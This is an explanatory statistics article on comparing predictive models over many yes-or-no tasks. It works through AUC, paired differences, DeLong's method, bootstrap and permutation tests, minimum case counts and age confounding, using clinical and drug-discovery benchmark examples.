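# Comparing many predictive models over thousands of tasks: paired AUC differences, bootstrap intervals and corrected Wilcoxon tests

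## Models, tasks and the AUC

A multi-task model comparison is a study that scores several predictive models on many yes-or-no prediction problems to find which predicts best across the whole set. Such studies are now common in medicine and drug discovery, because a single database of patient records or chemical tests contains hundreds or thousands of outcomes to predict. One problem might be whether a patient in intensive care will develop kidney injury within two days, and another whether a compound will block a particular protein. The raw result is a table with a column for each model and a row for each problem, where each cell holds that model's score on that problem. The hard part is using this table to justify a claim that one model is better than another, because the problems can differ enormously and every score is partly luck.

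Each of these problems is a *task*: one yes-or-no question with its own outcome, population and time window. Where the outcome is a medical event, researchers also call the task an *endpoint*. A test case in which the outcome occurred is a *positive*, the remaining cases are negatives, and the share of positives among the test cases is the task's *prevalence*. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, tested 12 models on hospital records. Here are their results for four of those models on five tasks from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of records from a Boston hospital:

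| Task | Positives (prevalence) | MEDS-Tab-large | MEDS-EIC-AR | ICU-XGBoost | BEHRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days of discharge | 11,283 (20.9%) | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.722 |
| Acute kidney injury within 48 hours | 547 (9.0%) | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.798 | 0.577 |
| Death within 90 days of discharge | 2,755 (5.1%) | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.839 | 0.907 |
| Invasive ventilation within 12 hours | 69 (1.2%) | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.521 |
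| Circulatory failure within 8 hours | 45 (0.9%) | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.424 |

MEDS-Tab-large and ICU-XGBoost both use boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. MEDS-Tab-large uses almost six million automatically generated features, while ICU-XGBoost uses a short list chosen on clinical grounds. MEDS-EIC-AR is a neural network first trained to predict the next event in a patient's record. BEHRT, a neural network from 2019, takes in mainly slow-changing information such as diagnoses, which may be why it comes close to the best models at predicting death within 90 days but does worse than chance at predicting circulatory failure within 8 hours.

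### Counting pairs

The number in each cell is an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUROC). The curve plots the share of positives that a model catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a plainer meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half:

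AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ the score of a random negative.

For example, a model scores six patients, two of whom go on to develop kidney injury. It gives those two 0.80 and 0.40, and the other four 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Two positives and four negatives make eight pairs. A pair counts as 1 point if the positive has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied. The positive at 0.80 is above all four negatives, which gives 4 points. The positive at 0.40 is below one negative, tied with one and above two, which gives 2.5 points. The AUC is 6.5 / 8, or about 0.81. A model that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1.

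This sum depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved all six scores, the AUC would stay at 0.81, so a high AUC is not evidence that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. The AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence. Duplicating each of the four negatives lowers the prevalence from 33% to 20%, but the pairs double to 16 and the points double to 13, so the AUC is the same. This is a large part of the AUC's appeal for tables whose rows range from under 1% positives to over 50%. Rare outcomes still make the AUC noisy, because they leave few positives to count. In the example, each positive patient is in half of the pairs.

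### Where the tables come from

Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues (2025), in *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset*, trained a neural network on the records of 502,489 participants in UK Biobank, a British volunteer cohort, to predict the onset of 1,741 endpoints, each with at least 100 new cases during follow-up. For each endpoint they compared a model that had only age and sex with one that also had the network's summary of the person's medical history. They measured prediction with the C-index, a relative of the AUC for outcomes with a date. Among pairs of people where it is clear who fell ill first, the C-index is the share in which that person had the higher predicted risk. Adding the medical history significantly improved prediction for 1,546 endpoints, made no significant difference for 182 and worsened it for 13.

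Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the architecture of the language model GPT-2 to sequences of diagnoses instead of words. Their model, Delphi-2M, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. There were enough cases to compute an AUC for 906 diagnoses in men and 957 in women, and the average AUC was about 0.76. The same disease in men and in women makes two rows here, so the number of rows depends partly on how the researchers divide the population. It also depends on which models they compare, and the comparison with MILTON, a model that uses blood tests and other biomarkers, covered 410 diagnoses.

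Filters that remove tasks from a table can matter more. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* began with 1,243 diseases that a model might detect from an electrocardiogram. The researchers dropped those that the model could not detect with statistical significance, then those with too few recordings at either of two hospitals, and focused on the remaining 566. Any average over those rows covers only diseases that the model was already found to detect, which are easier for it than diseases in general.

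In drug discovery the rows are assays, laboratory tests that measure what each of many compounds does to a biological target. *Validating the validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2020) reanalysed a benchmark that Mayr and coworkers had extracted from the public database ChEMBL, and interpreted it differently. The benchmark has about 456,000 compounds and over 1,300 assays, which range from roughly 100 compounds to more than 30,000. Mayr and coworkers used an automatic rule to convert each assay's measurements into active or inactive, so each assay became one task with the active compounds as positives. One small assay had a test set of 32 active compounds and 3 inactive ones, a prevalence of 91%, whereas in a real search for drugs most compounds would be inactive.

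### Tasks drawn at random

Besides using existing diseases and assays as tasks, researchers can generate tasks from electronic health records, treating each record as a list of dated codes for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and procedures. Each task combines a code with a time horizon. A patient's label at a given moment is "yes" if the code appears in the record after that moment and before the horizon ends. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) used such tasks both to train and to test a model, with 11,467 codes and a 30-day horizon. They treated the label as unknown if the patient's record ended before the 30 days were up.

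Random draws often produce questions that no doctor would ask. Pollet and McDermott's include whether a nurse will remove a 22-gauge intravenous catheter within 2 days (prevalence 2%), whether a portable chest X-ray will take place within 731 days (33%) and whether a result for mean corpuscular haemoglobin, a routine blood measurement, will enter the record within one day (51%). An expert-written task takes more work because it needs a triggering event, a moment of prediction, a horizon and, where appropriate, a rule that excludes patients who already have the condition. In their kidney-injury task, for instance, the trigger is admission to intensive care, the prediction is made 24 hours later and the horizon is 48 hours.

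Pollet and McDermott tested whether generated tasks rank models in the same order as expert-written ones. They re-implemented 12 models first released publicly between 2016 and 2025, using one AI coding agent per model and a common template so that each model got the same effort. They trained all 12 on MIMIC-IV, which covers 364,627 patients, and on NWICU, an intensive-care dataset from Northwestern that covers 25,923. Each dataset had 10 generated and 10 expert-written tasks. Generated tasks had to have at least 150 test cases in the smaller class, and expert-written tasks at least 40. The two datasets and two task types give four settings of ten tasks each, and 480 AUCs in all.

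Two settings agree on a pair of models if the same model has the higher AUC in both, averaged over the ten tasks in each setting. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and about 50% agreement would be expected by chance. Across the six pairings of the four settings, agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, always significantly above chance. Generated tasks on MIMIC-IV agreed with generated tasks on NWICU for 92% of pairs, and with expert tasks on MIMIC-IV for 91%. In all four settings, MEDS-Tab-large ranked first and the same three models filled the bottom three places.

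Agreement is lowest between the two kinds of task within NWICU, where the patients come from the same hospital system and only the questions differ. There, 50 of the 66 model pairs keep their order. RETAIN, a neural network from 2016, ranks third of 12 on the randomly generated tasks and ninth on the expert ones, while ICU-XGBoost rises from eighth to third. Random tasks therefore seem good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but less reliable for ranking the models in the middle. Ten tasks per setting and two datasets are too few to rely on the exact percentages.

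Chandak and colleagues cited this result in a later version of *EveryQuery* as their reason for testing on random questions. They drew 1,000 questions per dataset and excluded any with fewer than 40 positive cases.

### Three sources of chance and two questions

Suppose model A has a mean AUC 0.01 above model B's. Luck could have produced that gap in three places.

The results depend on the patients, the tasks and the training run. The test set is a sample, and other patients from the same hospital would have given slightly different AUCs in every cell. The choice of tasks can change a model's rank, as when RETAIN fell from third to ninth with only the tasks changed. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training data in a random order, so running the same code twice on the same data yields two somewhat different models.

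Most published intervals cover only some of this variation. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026), a comparison on chest X-rays, and *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), on diabetic eye disease, both hold the trained models fixed and give intervals only for variation in the test cases. Pollet and McDermott accounted for variation across patients and tasks but did not repeat the training, because it would have taken too much computing time. Fine-tuning MOTOR, one of the larger neural networks in their comparison, took about 64 hours per generated task on MIMIC-IV, so five repeats over ten tasks would take more than four months of continuous computing for one model on one dataset.

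Which sources of variation matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that plans to predict ten particular complications needs to know which model is better *on these tasks*. Its tasks are fixed, so chance enters only through the patients and, if the hospital will retrain the model, the training run. A researcher who recommends a method to people with other problems needs to know which model would be better *on further tasks like these*. The tasks are then themselves a sample, and a model that wins by a wide margin on a handful of them and loses narrowly on the rest gives much weaker grounds for the recommendation.

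The phrase "tasks like these" has an exact meaning for generated tasks, because the researcher wrote the rule that draws a code and a horizon and could use it to draw more. The 1,741 endpoints in UK Biobank cover nearly every disease with enough cases, so there are few other tasks to generalise to, at least within that cohort. Expert-written tasks are not a random sample, so anyone who generalises from ten complications that a clinical team thought important is assuming that another team's list would look similar.

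### The usual one-line report

Most papers summarize the table in one line. Chandak and colleagues compared their model with MEDS-EIC-AR, which in their set-up simulates 20 possible futures for each patient and counts how often the event occurs. Their model had the higher AUC on 32 of 39 random tasks, with a mean gain of 0.160 (95% interval 0.104 to 0.216) and a Wilcoxon p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The *mean gain* measures how much better the model is than its rival. The *per-task difference* is the model's AUC minus the rival's on the same test cases, and the mean gain is the average of these differences, with every task weighted equally. Here the two models' mean AUCs are 0.843 and 0.683, so the mean gain is 0.160.

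The interval shows how precisely the study has estimated that gain. Loosely, it is the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well. Its meaning depends on which source of chance it accounts for. An interval that accounts only for which patients were sampled can be narrow and still give little information about the gain on the next 39 tasks.

The p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is used to show that the advantage is consistent and unlikely to be due to chance. The test ranks the per-task differences by size and estimates how often a pattern at least as lopsided would arise if the differences were symmetric around zero. *PORTER* (2026) follows the standard procedure, applying a two-sided test to per-task AUC differences over 74 tasks from the SickKids hospital in Toronto. When a study makes several such comparisons, each one adds to the chance of a false positive, so most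 authors apply the *Holm correction*, a stepwise adjustment that limits the chance of even one false positive in a *family*, the set of tests they choose to treat together. Chandak and colleagues made one main comparison on those tasks and reported its p-value without the correction.

The gain and the p-value measure different things. *MedFeat* (2026) compares a method for generating features from medical tables with five rivals on seven tasks. The mean gains range from 1.34 to 20.18 AUC points out of 100, but the corrected p-value is 0.039 in all five cases. This is the lowest value possible with seven tasks, because winning on all seven by chance has a one-sided probability of 1 in 128, which the correction multiplies by five. *TabOmics* (2026), a comparison of models for biological data, uses p-values to summarize how consistent the results are across tasks, alongside win counts and median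 differences, which is probably the safest way to read p-values.

Even a careful summary like this leaves out details that some readers would want. Chandak and colleagues' model lost on seven tasks, mostly by small margins, with a median loss of 0.08 against a median win of 0.21. But those seven included three of the five diagnosis tasks, so the model with the lower mean AUC won more of them.

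## The paired difference on one task

Every per-task difference has some error because the test set is limited. The size of that error depends mainly on how many positives the task has and whether both models scored the same patients.

### The standard error of one AUC

The usual measure of this error is the *standard error* (SE), the typical distance between the AUC on one random test set and the AUC that the same model would get with unlimited patients. The AUC plus or minus about two standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. A widely used formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, who were writing for radiologists comparing imaging methods. For an AUC of A, P positives and N negatives:

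SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. They appear in the formula because the pairs behind an AUC overlap. Each positive is in N pairs, so a positive with an unusually low score ranks below the negative in many of them. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would remain and the error would be far smaller.

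Researchers can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores, but there is a shortcut that needs only the AUC. If the scores of positives and negatives both follow exponential distributions, then:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed. They also checked the shortcut on 109 CT images that one reader had rated from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". It gave a standard error of 0.031, compared with 0.032 from the ratings themselves.

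For a model with an AUC of 0.80 on a task with 10 positives and 10,000 negatives, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The numerator is 0.16 + 9 × 0.0267 + 9,999 × 0.0711, or about 711. Dividing by the 100,000 positive-negative pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.084, so the 95% interval is about 0.63 to 0.97. With 1,000 positives instead of 10, the standard error is 0.0086 and the interval is 0.78 to 0.82.

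Nearly all of that 711 comes from the last term, which grows in proportion to N. Dividing by P × N cancels the N and leaves SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²) / P. Extra negatives therefore barely reduce the standard error, which with 10 positives is 0.085 for 1,000 negatives and 0.084 for a million. The smaller class limits the precision, and in the drug assay with 32 active compounds and 3 inactive ones, that is the inactive class.

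In simulations, *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) also found that the AUC's bias and variability depend on the size of the smaller class, not the event rate. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* kept the total number of cases at 1,000 while lowering prevalence from 50% to 2.5%. The average AUC stayed near 0.76, but its standard error rose from 0.001 to 0.005. These appear to be standard errors of the mean over 100 simulated datasets, so a single dataset with 25 positives would have a standard error of about 0.05, close to the 0.056 from the formula.

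A task with a very rare outcome can still have plenty of positives. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023) cites a study of 10.3 million mental health visits, about 0.02% of which were followed by suicide. That is roughly 2,000 positive visits, enough for a standard error near 0.006 at an AUC of 0.80. The true standard error would be somewhat larger, because the formula treats every case as independent and several of those visits can belong to the same person.

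The interval of plus or minus two standard errors is also unreliable near an AUC of 1. With 10 positives and an AUC of 0.95, it runs from 0.86 to an impossible 1.04. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates near 1 have a longer tail towards 0.5, and recommended an asymmetric interval.

### Scoring both models on the same patients

Let A and B now stand for the AUCs of two models on one task. The variance (the square of the standard error) of their difference is:

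Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two errors vary together. It is zero if each model has its own test patients. In that case, with 10 positives per model and AUCs near 0.80, the standard error of the difference is 0.119, which is larger than for either AUC alone.

Much of the error cancels when both models are scored on the same patients. Suppose one of the ten positives has a record with no warning of the outcome. Both models give that patient a low score and both AUCs drop, but the difference stays about the same. The covariance equals the correlation between the two AUCs times their two standard errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.0071 × (1 − 0.9), and the standard error falls from 0.119 to 0.038.

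By the sample-size formula in Hanley and McNeil, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 requires about 12,000 positives and 12,000 negatives for each model, using separate patients and a one-sided 5% test. Scoring both models on the same patients reduces this to about 1,200 of each in total if the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.9. Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that their sample-size table did not suit models scored on the same cases. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) corrects for this with a table that converts the correlation between two sets of ratings into a correlation between the AUCs. The table assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

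Both models must be scored on exactly the same patients. If one model cannot score patients who lack a certain blood test, the analyst should either drop those patients for both models or give the first model a way to handle the missing value. Otherwise the AUC difference partly reflects which patients were left out.

You can't calculate the standard error of a difference from a published table of AUCs, because the table doesn't give the covariance. In the MIMIC-IV results of Pollet and McDermott, MEDS-Tab-large beats MEDS-EIC-AR by 0.056 at predicting invasive ventilation, a task with 69 positives. By the formula, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is about 0.014, a quarter of the gap. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.029 and the evidence is borderline. On circulatory failure, with 45 positives,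 the gap is only 0.016, and the standard error is 0.014 even if the correlation is 0.9.

### DeLong's method

The standard way to estimate the covariance from the scores is the method in DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from the statistical software maker MedCalc, recommends it over the 1983 table.

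The method begins by giving each patient a *placement value*. For a positive, this is the share of negatives with a lower score, counting ties as half. For a negative, it is the share of positives with a higher score. Here are the six patients from the earlier AUC example, with a second model added:

| Patient | Model A score | Model B score | Placement, A | Placement, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
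| Positive 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Negative 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Negative 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average placement value among the positives equals the AUC, and so does the average among the negatives. Either average gives an AUC of 0.8125 for model A and 0.75 for model B, a difference of 0.0625.

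The variance of each AUC is the variance of the placement values among the positives divided by the number of positives, plus the same quantity for the negatives. This gives 0.049 for model A and 0.083 for model B. The variance among the positives corresponds to Q₂ − A² in the 1982 formula, but here it is measured from the patients instead of derived from an assumed distribution.

The covariance is calculated the same way as the variance, but with the covariance of the two models' placement values in place of the variance. It is 0.052, which gives a correlation of about 0.81 between the AUCs. The variance of the difference is 0.049 + 0.083 − 2 × 0.052, or 0.029 when computed from unrounded values, and its square root is 0.17. Applying the variance calculation to the last column gives the same answer, so the method is in effect a paired test on placement values.

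Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.0625 / 0.17 = 0.37. Under a normal distribution, the two-sided p-value is 0.71 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.27 to 0.39, so six patients are far too few to tell these models apart.

A task with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives has 10 million positive-negative pairs, and a study may have hundreds of tasks. Sorting the scores gives the same placement values without comparing every pair. WORC, an open-source toolkit for medical image analysis, uses a fast sorting-based method that Sun and Xu published in 2014.

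With few cases, DeLong's 95% interval contains the true AUC less than 95% of the time. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, simulated 10,000 test sets of 10 positives and 10 negatives and computed the interval for a single AUC. It contained the true AUC 90% of the time when that AUC was about 0.76, but only 79% of the time when it was about 0.92. With 100 cases in each class, coverage was close to 94% for both AUCs. If a model ranks all ten positives above every negative, every placement value is 1 and the estimated variance is zero, as though the AUC were known to be exactly 1. The paper also proves that DeLong's interval is identical to an older one by Sen, so software options with either name compute the same interval.

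### Resampling patients and swapping models

The *paired patient bootstrap* estimates the same standard error by resampling. It draws a random sample of patients with replacement, keeps both models' scores attached to each patient, and recomputes the difference in AUC on every sample. The standard deviation of these differences is the estimate. Pollet and McDermott drew 2,000 samples per dataset and used the same samples for all models and tasks, which preserves the errors they share.

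The bootstrap can keep all the cases from one patient together, whereas the usual form of DeLong's method treats them as if they came from different people. This matters for a task like readmission, where one person can be discharged several times. Unlike DeLong's method, the bootstrap also works for measures other than the AUC. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 resamples to compare models by balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases in each class that a model gets right, averaged across classes.

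One of their results shows why a bootstrap p-value needs a sanity check. On a three-class skin cancer task with 397 test cases, their model scored 0.871 and its nearest rival 0.868, with a p-value below 0.001. A gap of 0.003 reflects a net difference of a few slides at most, and resampling slides should erase or reverse it much more often than once in a thousand draws. In general, a common mistake that makes p-values too small is to run a second test on the bootstrap replicates as if each were a new patient. The p-value then shrinks with more draws, even though the study has no more data.

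A bootstrap can't make up for having few positives. With 10 positives, an average draw has about 6.5 different ones, and no draw includes a kind of positive patient absent from the original ten. With very few positives, some draws have none, so their AUC is undefined. This happens in 9% of draws for the six patients in the table. Drawing positives and negatives separately avoids undefined AUCs but doesn't add information. A model that ranks every positive above every negative still gets an AUC of 1 on every draw.

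The *label-swap permutation test* checks the hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable, so that it would not matter which one had produced which score. Each round independently swaps the two models' results for each patient with probability 1/2, then recomputes the difference in AUC. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large in absolute value as the observed one. Because the two models may use different scales, the test should swap each patient's rank within each model instead of the raw scores.

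Six patients allow 64 patterns of swaps, few enough to check them all. In 48 of them the difference is at least 0.0625 in absolute value, so the p-value is 48/64 = 0.75, close to the 0.71 from DeLong's method.

The permutation test doesn't rely on a normal curve, so it is less prone to false alarms with few positives, but it has low power. When negatives are plentiful, swapping them barely changes the result, so the p-value depends almost entirely on the positives. Five positives have only 32 swap patterns, so even if all five favour the same model, the two-sided p-value is about 2/32, or 0.06. It takes six positives to get below 0.05. The test also gives no interval for the AUC difference. It tests whether the models are interchangeable, which is a stricter condition than equal AUCs, because two models can have the same AUC while one is better at finding the clearest cases and the other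 at sorting the doubtful ones.

For most tasks with a hundred or more cases in the smaller class, any of the three methods should work, and DeLong's is the quickest. For tasks with about ten positives, a result that is significant only under DeLong's method or the bootstrap is not very reliable.

### How many positives are enough

Many studies drop tasks with too few cases. Pollet and McDermott based their minimum on a rule of thumb, that the standard error of an AUC is at most about 1 / (2√n), where n is the size of the smaller class. By this rule, their floors of 150 cases for generated tasks and 40 for expert-written ones correspond to standard errors of 0.041 and 0.079. The table compares the rule with the 1982 formula for an AUC of 0.80 and 10,000 negatives:

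| Positives | Rule of thumb, 1 / (2√n) | Formula, one AUC | Formula, difference at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 150 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0086 | 0.0038 |

The rule is a worst case, so it gives almost double the formula's standard error at an AUC of 0.80 and about 2.4 times as much at 0.90. Suppose that each case in the smaller class is paired with a different case from the larger one. The share of these n independent comparisons that the model gets right has a variance of A(1 − A) / n, which is at most 1 / (4n). The AUC averages this share over every possible pairing, and averaging cannot increase the variance. So, if the cases are independent, the standard error is at most 1 / (2√n), whatever the distribution of scores.

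The formula can underestimate the standard error, because real scores need not follow the distributions it assumes. Suppose a model ranks 80% of positives above every negative and the other 20% below every negative, perhaps because those patients have no earlier record. Its AUC is 0.80, but with 10 positives the standard error is 0.126, not the 0.084 the formula gives. The rule of thumb is therefore reasonable for deciding which tasks to drop, but too pessimistic to use as the actual standard error.

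A comparison depends on the smallest gap the task can detect, which neither column for a single AUC shows. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.02 with 150 positives and about 0.04 with 40. In the MIMIC-IV results, MEDS-Tab-large leads MEDS-EIC-AR by an average of 0.027 across the expert-written tasks and 0.008 across the generated ones. A typical generated task just above the minimum could not confirm a lead of 0.008 on its own.

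*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests roughly 50 cases per class, while noting that the number depends on the significance level that the researcher wants. It is better to work backwards from the smallest gap of interest. When negatives are plentiful, the number of positives needed is about:

n = 2(1 − r)(Q₂ − A²) / SE²

where r is the correlation between the two AUCs and SE is the target standard error of their difference. For a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the target is 0.005. At an AUC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.9, this takes about 570 positives. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes more than 2,800. A pilot run of both models on a few tasks can show which correlation is realistic.

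Raising the minimum changes which tasks a study includes. Applying Pollet and McDermott's minimum of 150 to the 20 expert-written tasks would have removed 6 of them. These are circulatory failure and invasive ventilation on MIMIC-IV, and kidney injury, starting sedation, starting broad-spectrum antibiotics and starting drugs that raise blood pressure on NWICU. They are among the most urgent events in the set. A lower minimum keeps them but adds noisier results to any average. Researchers should set the minimum from case counts before they see any AUCs, so that they can't choose the one that favors their model.

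### One trained model, one task

DeLong's method, the patient bootstrap and the permutation test all ignore variation between training runs. In another simulation, Kampf and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with 100 predictors to 800 cases and tested them on 200. DeLong's 95% interval contained the AUC of the fitted model 95% of the time, but it contained the AUC of a logistic regression with the true coefficients only 68% of the time, because 800 cases are too few to estimate 100 coefficients well. With ten times as much data, the second percentage rose to 90%. Researchers who claim that one method beats another should therefore train each method several times, ideally on different samples of the training data.

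Even a large task also gives little evidence about how two models compare on another task. Across the expert-written tasks on MIMIC-IV, 15% of the comparisons between two models on one task reversed the order of their ten-task averages. Some of those reversals are due to chance, but others are too large for that. BEHRT's AUC for death within 90 days of discharge is 0.068 higher than that of ICU-XGBoost. With 2,755 deaths, that is about 11 standard errors by the 1982 formula, even without reducing the standard error to account for both models being scored on the same patients. On circulatory failure, BEHRT's AUC is 0.46 lower than that of ICU-XGBoost.

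## Averaging AUC over unlike tasks

Mean AUC has an exact meaning even when the tasks are unrelated. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative from the same task, with the task drawn at random from the list and ties counted as half. The mean gain is the change in that probability when one model replaces another. Every task has equal weight, so a disease with 50 cases counts as much as one with 5,000. The mean also depends on how many heart disease and skin disease tasks the compiler included, so the same two models can have a different mean gain on another reasonable list.

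### Labels with one to three positives

The rarest tasks have the noisiest AUCs, and a plain mean gives them the same weight as the others. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 28 papers on neural networks that learn from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Of these, 25 used the mean AUC over all labels, often called the macro-AUC, as their headline result. Ten gave no results for individual labels, and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

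The team then tested five pre-trained networks on PTB-XL, a public set of 21,837 ECGs. One part of the benchmark has 19 labels for the shape of the waveform, and each label is one task. MERL and KED, which had both learned by matching ECGs to text, came first and second with mean AUCs of 0.853 and 0.851. But the three rarest labels had only one, three and three positives in the test set. When the researchers dropped the four labels with fewer than 10 positives, KED came first with 0.862 and MERL fell to third with 0.847.

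A single label accounts for most of this swing. On non-specific ST elevation, which had three positives, MERL scored 0.92 and KED 0.59. Divided by 19 labels, that gap of 0.33 contributes 0.017 to MERL's mean lead, about eight times the lead itself. KED's 95% interval on this label ran from 0.30 to 0.94.

Suppose 15 labels have 150 positives each, four have three each, every AUC is 0.80 and the errors are independent. By the 1982 formula, the four rare labels supply 93% of the sampling variance of the mean. Noise from rare labels can hide the results from the other labels, though it doesn't bias the mean.

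The bootstrap intervals for the label with one positive are misleadingly narrow. KED's AUC interval was 0.96 to 0.98 and MERL's was 0.73 to 0.79, which makes the two models look clearly different. Every bootstrap sample that contains a positive contains the same one, so the intervals reflect only variation among the negatives. Another patient with the same diagnosis could have given a very different AUC.

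The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of positives, which the researchers should fix in advance. Dropping the four labels reduced the width of the interval for KED's mean from 0.048 to 0.030. Berger and colleagues' cut-off of 10 is lenient compared with the 40 and 150 that Pollet and McDermott used. The intervals for KED and MERL still overlap with this cut-off, so it doesn't settle which network is better.

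### Equal gains at different heights

Raising an AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 is usually much harder than raising it from 0.60 to 0.65, though both add 0.05. The first change cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 6% to 1%, while the second cuts it from 40% to 35%.

One way to express this uses the *binormal model*, which assumes that the scores of positives and negatives follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so:

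AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)  and  d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another option is the logit, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which is the logarithm of the odds that the model orders a pair correctly. The table compares the two rises on each scale.

| Rise in AUC | Raw gain | Logit gain | d′ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 1.09 |

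The choice of scale can change which model wins. Suppose a new model raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.65 on one task and lowers it from 0.94 to 0.92 on another. Its mean gain in raw AUC is +0.015. On the d′ scale it gains 0.19 and loses 0.21, so the mean is slightly negative. On the logit scale the mean is −0.05.

Transformed scales are unstable when the AUC is near 1. On complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that is easy to see on an ECG, Berger and colleagues report AUCs of 0.998 for KED and 0.999 for MERL, with practically identical intervals. On the d′ scale, this difference of 0.001 becomes 0.30, which is larger than the difference between AUCs of 0.60 and 0.65 on the same scale. An AUC of exactly 1, which is common on tasks with few positives, gives an infinite d′ and an infinite logit. Analysts then have to cap the value, and their choice of cap can determine the mean.

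The raw scale is the better default because a gain of 0.05 always means five more correctly ordered pairs per hundred. Recomputing the mean gain on the logit or d′ scale, without tasks whose AUCs are very close to 1, is a useful check. If the mean gain changes sign, one model is better on the hard tasks and the other on the easy ones, so a single average is a poor summary.

### Age, sex and the mix of patients

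A model can reach a high AUC on many diseases from age alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people develop a disease. A model that uses only age group has an AUC of 0.72, although it can't distinguish between people in the same group. *Comprehensive benchmarking of machine learning methods for risk prediction modelling*, a UK Biobank study, included age and sex in every set of predictors because both are freely available and highly predictive of many diseases.

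A wider age range makes it easier to separate cases from controls by age, so AUCs from two cohorts are hard to compare even for the same disease. If one model uses age well and another does not, the first will also gain on hundreds of age-related diseases, all for the same reason.

One remedy is to compare people only with others of the same sex and similar age. Shmatko and colleagues stratified the AUCs of Delphi-2M this way, so its average of 0.76 does not simply reflect the fact that older people get ill more often. The average falls to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *DT-Transformer*, with the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They divided patients by sex and five-year age band, dropped groups with fewer than six cases of a disease, and averaged the AUCs of the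 remaining groups.

Stratifying leaves fewer cases in each group, so the AUC estimates within a disease become noisy, as they are for rare labels. In a group with six cases and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.11. A stratified AUC also measures only how well a model ranks people within a group, so it leaves out most of the benefit of using age. That benefit matters to a health service choosing whom to screen from the whole adult population.

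The other remedy is to report the gain over a baseline that uses only demographic information. DT-Transformer predicted patients' next diagnoses with a median AUC of 0.871 over 896 diseases, against 0.657 for a baseline that used age and sex. The next diagnosis typically came within 42 days, and many such predictions are probably easy because the patient is already being investigated. At three years the medians were 0.706 and 0.650, so the gain fell from 0.214 to 0.056.

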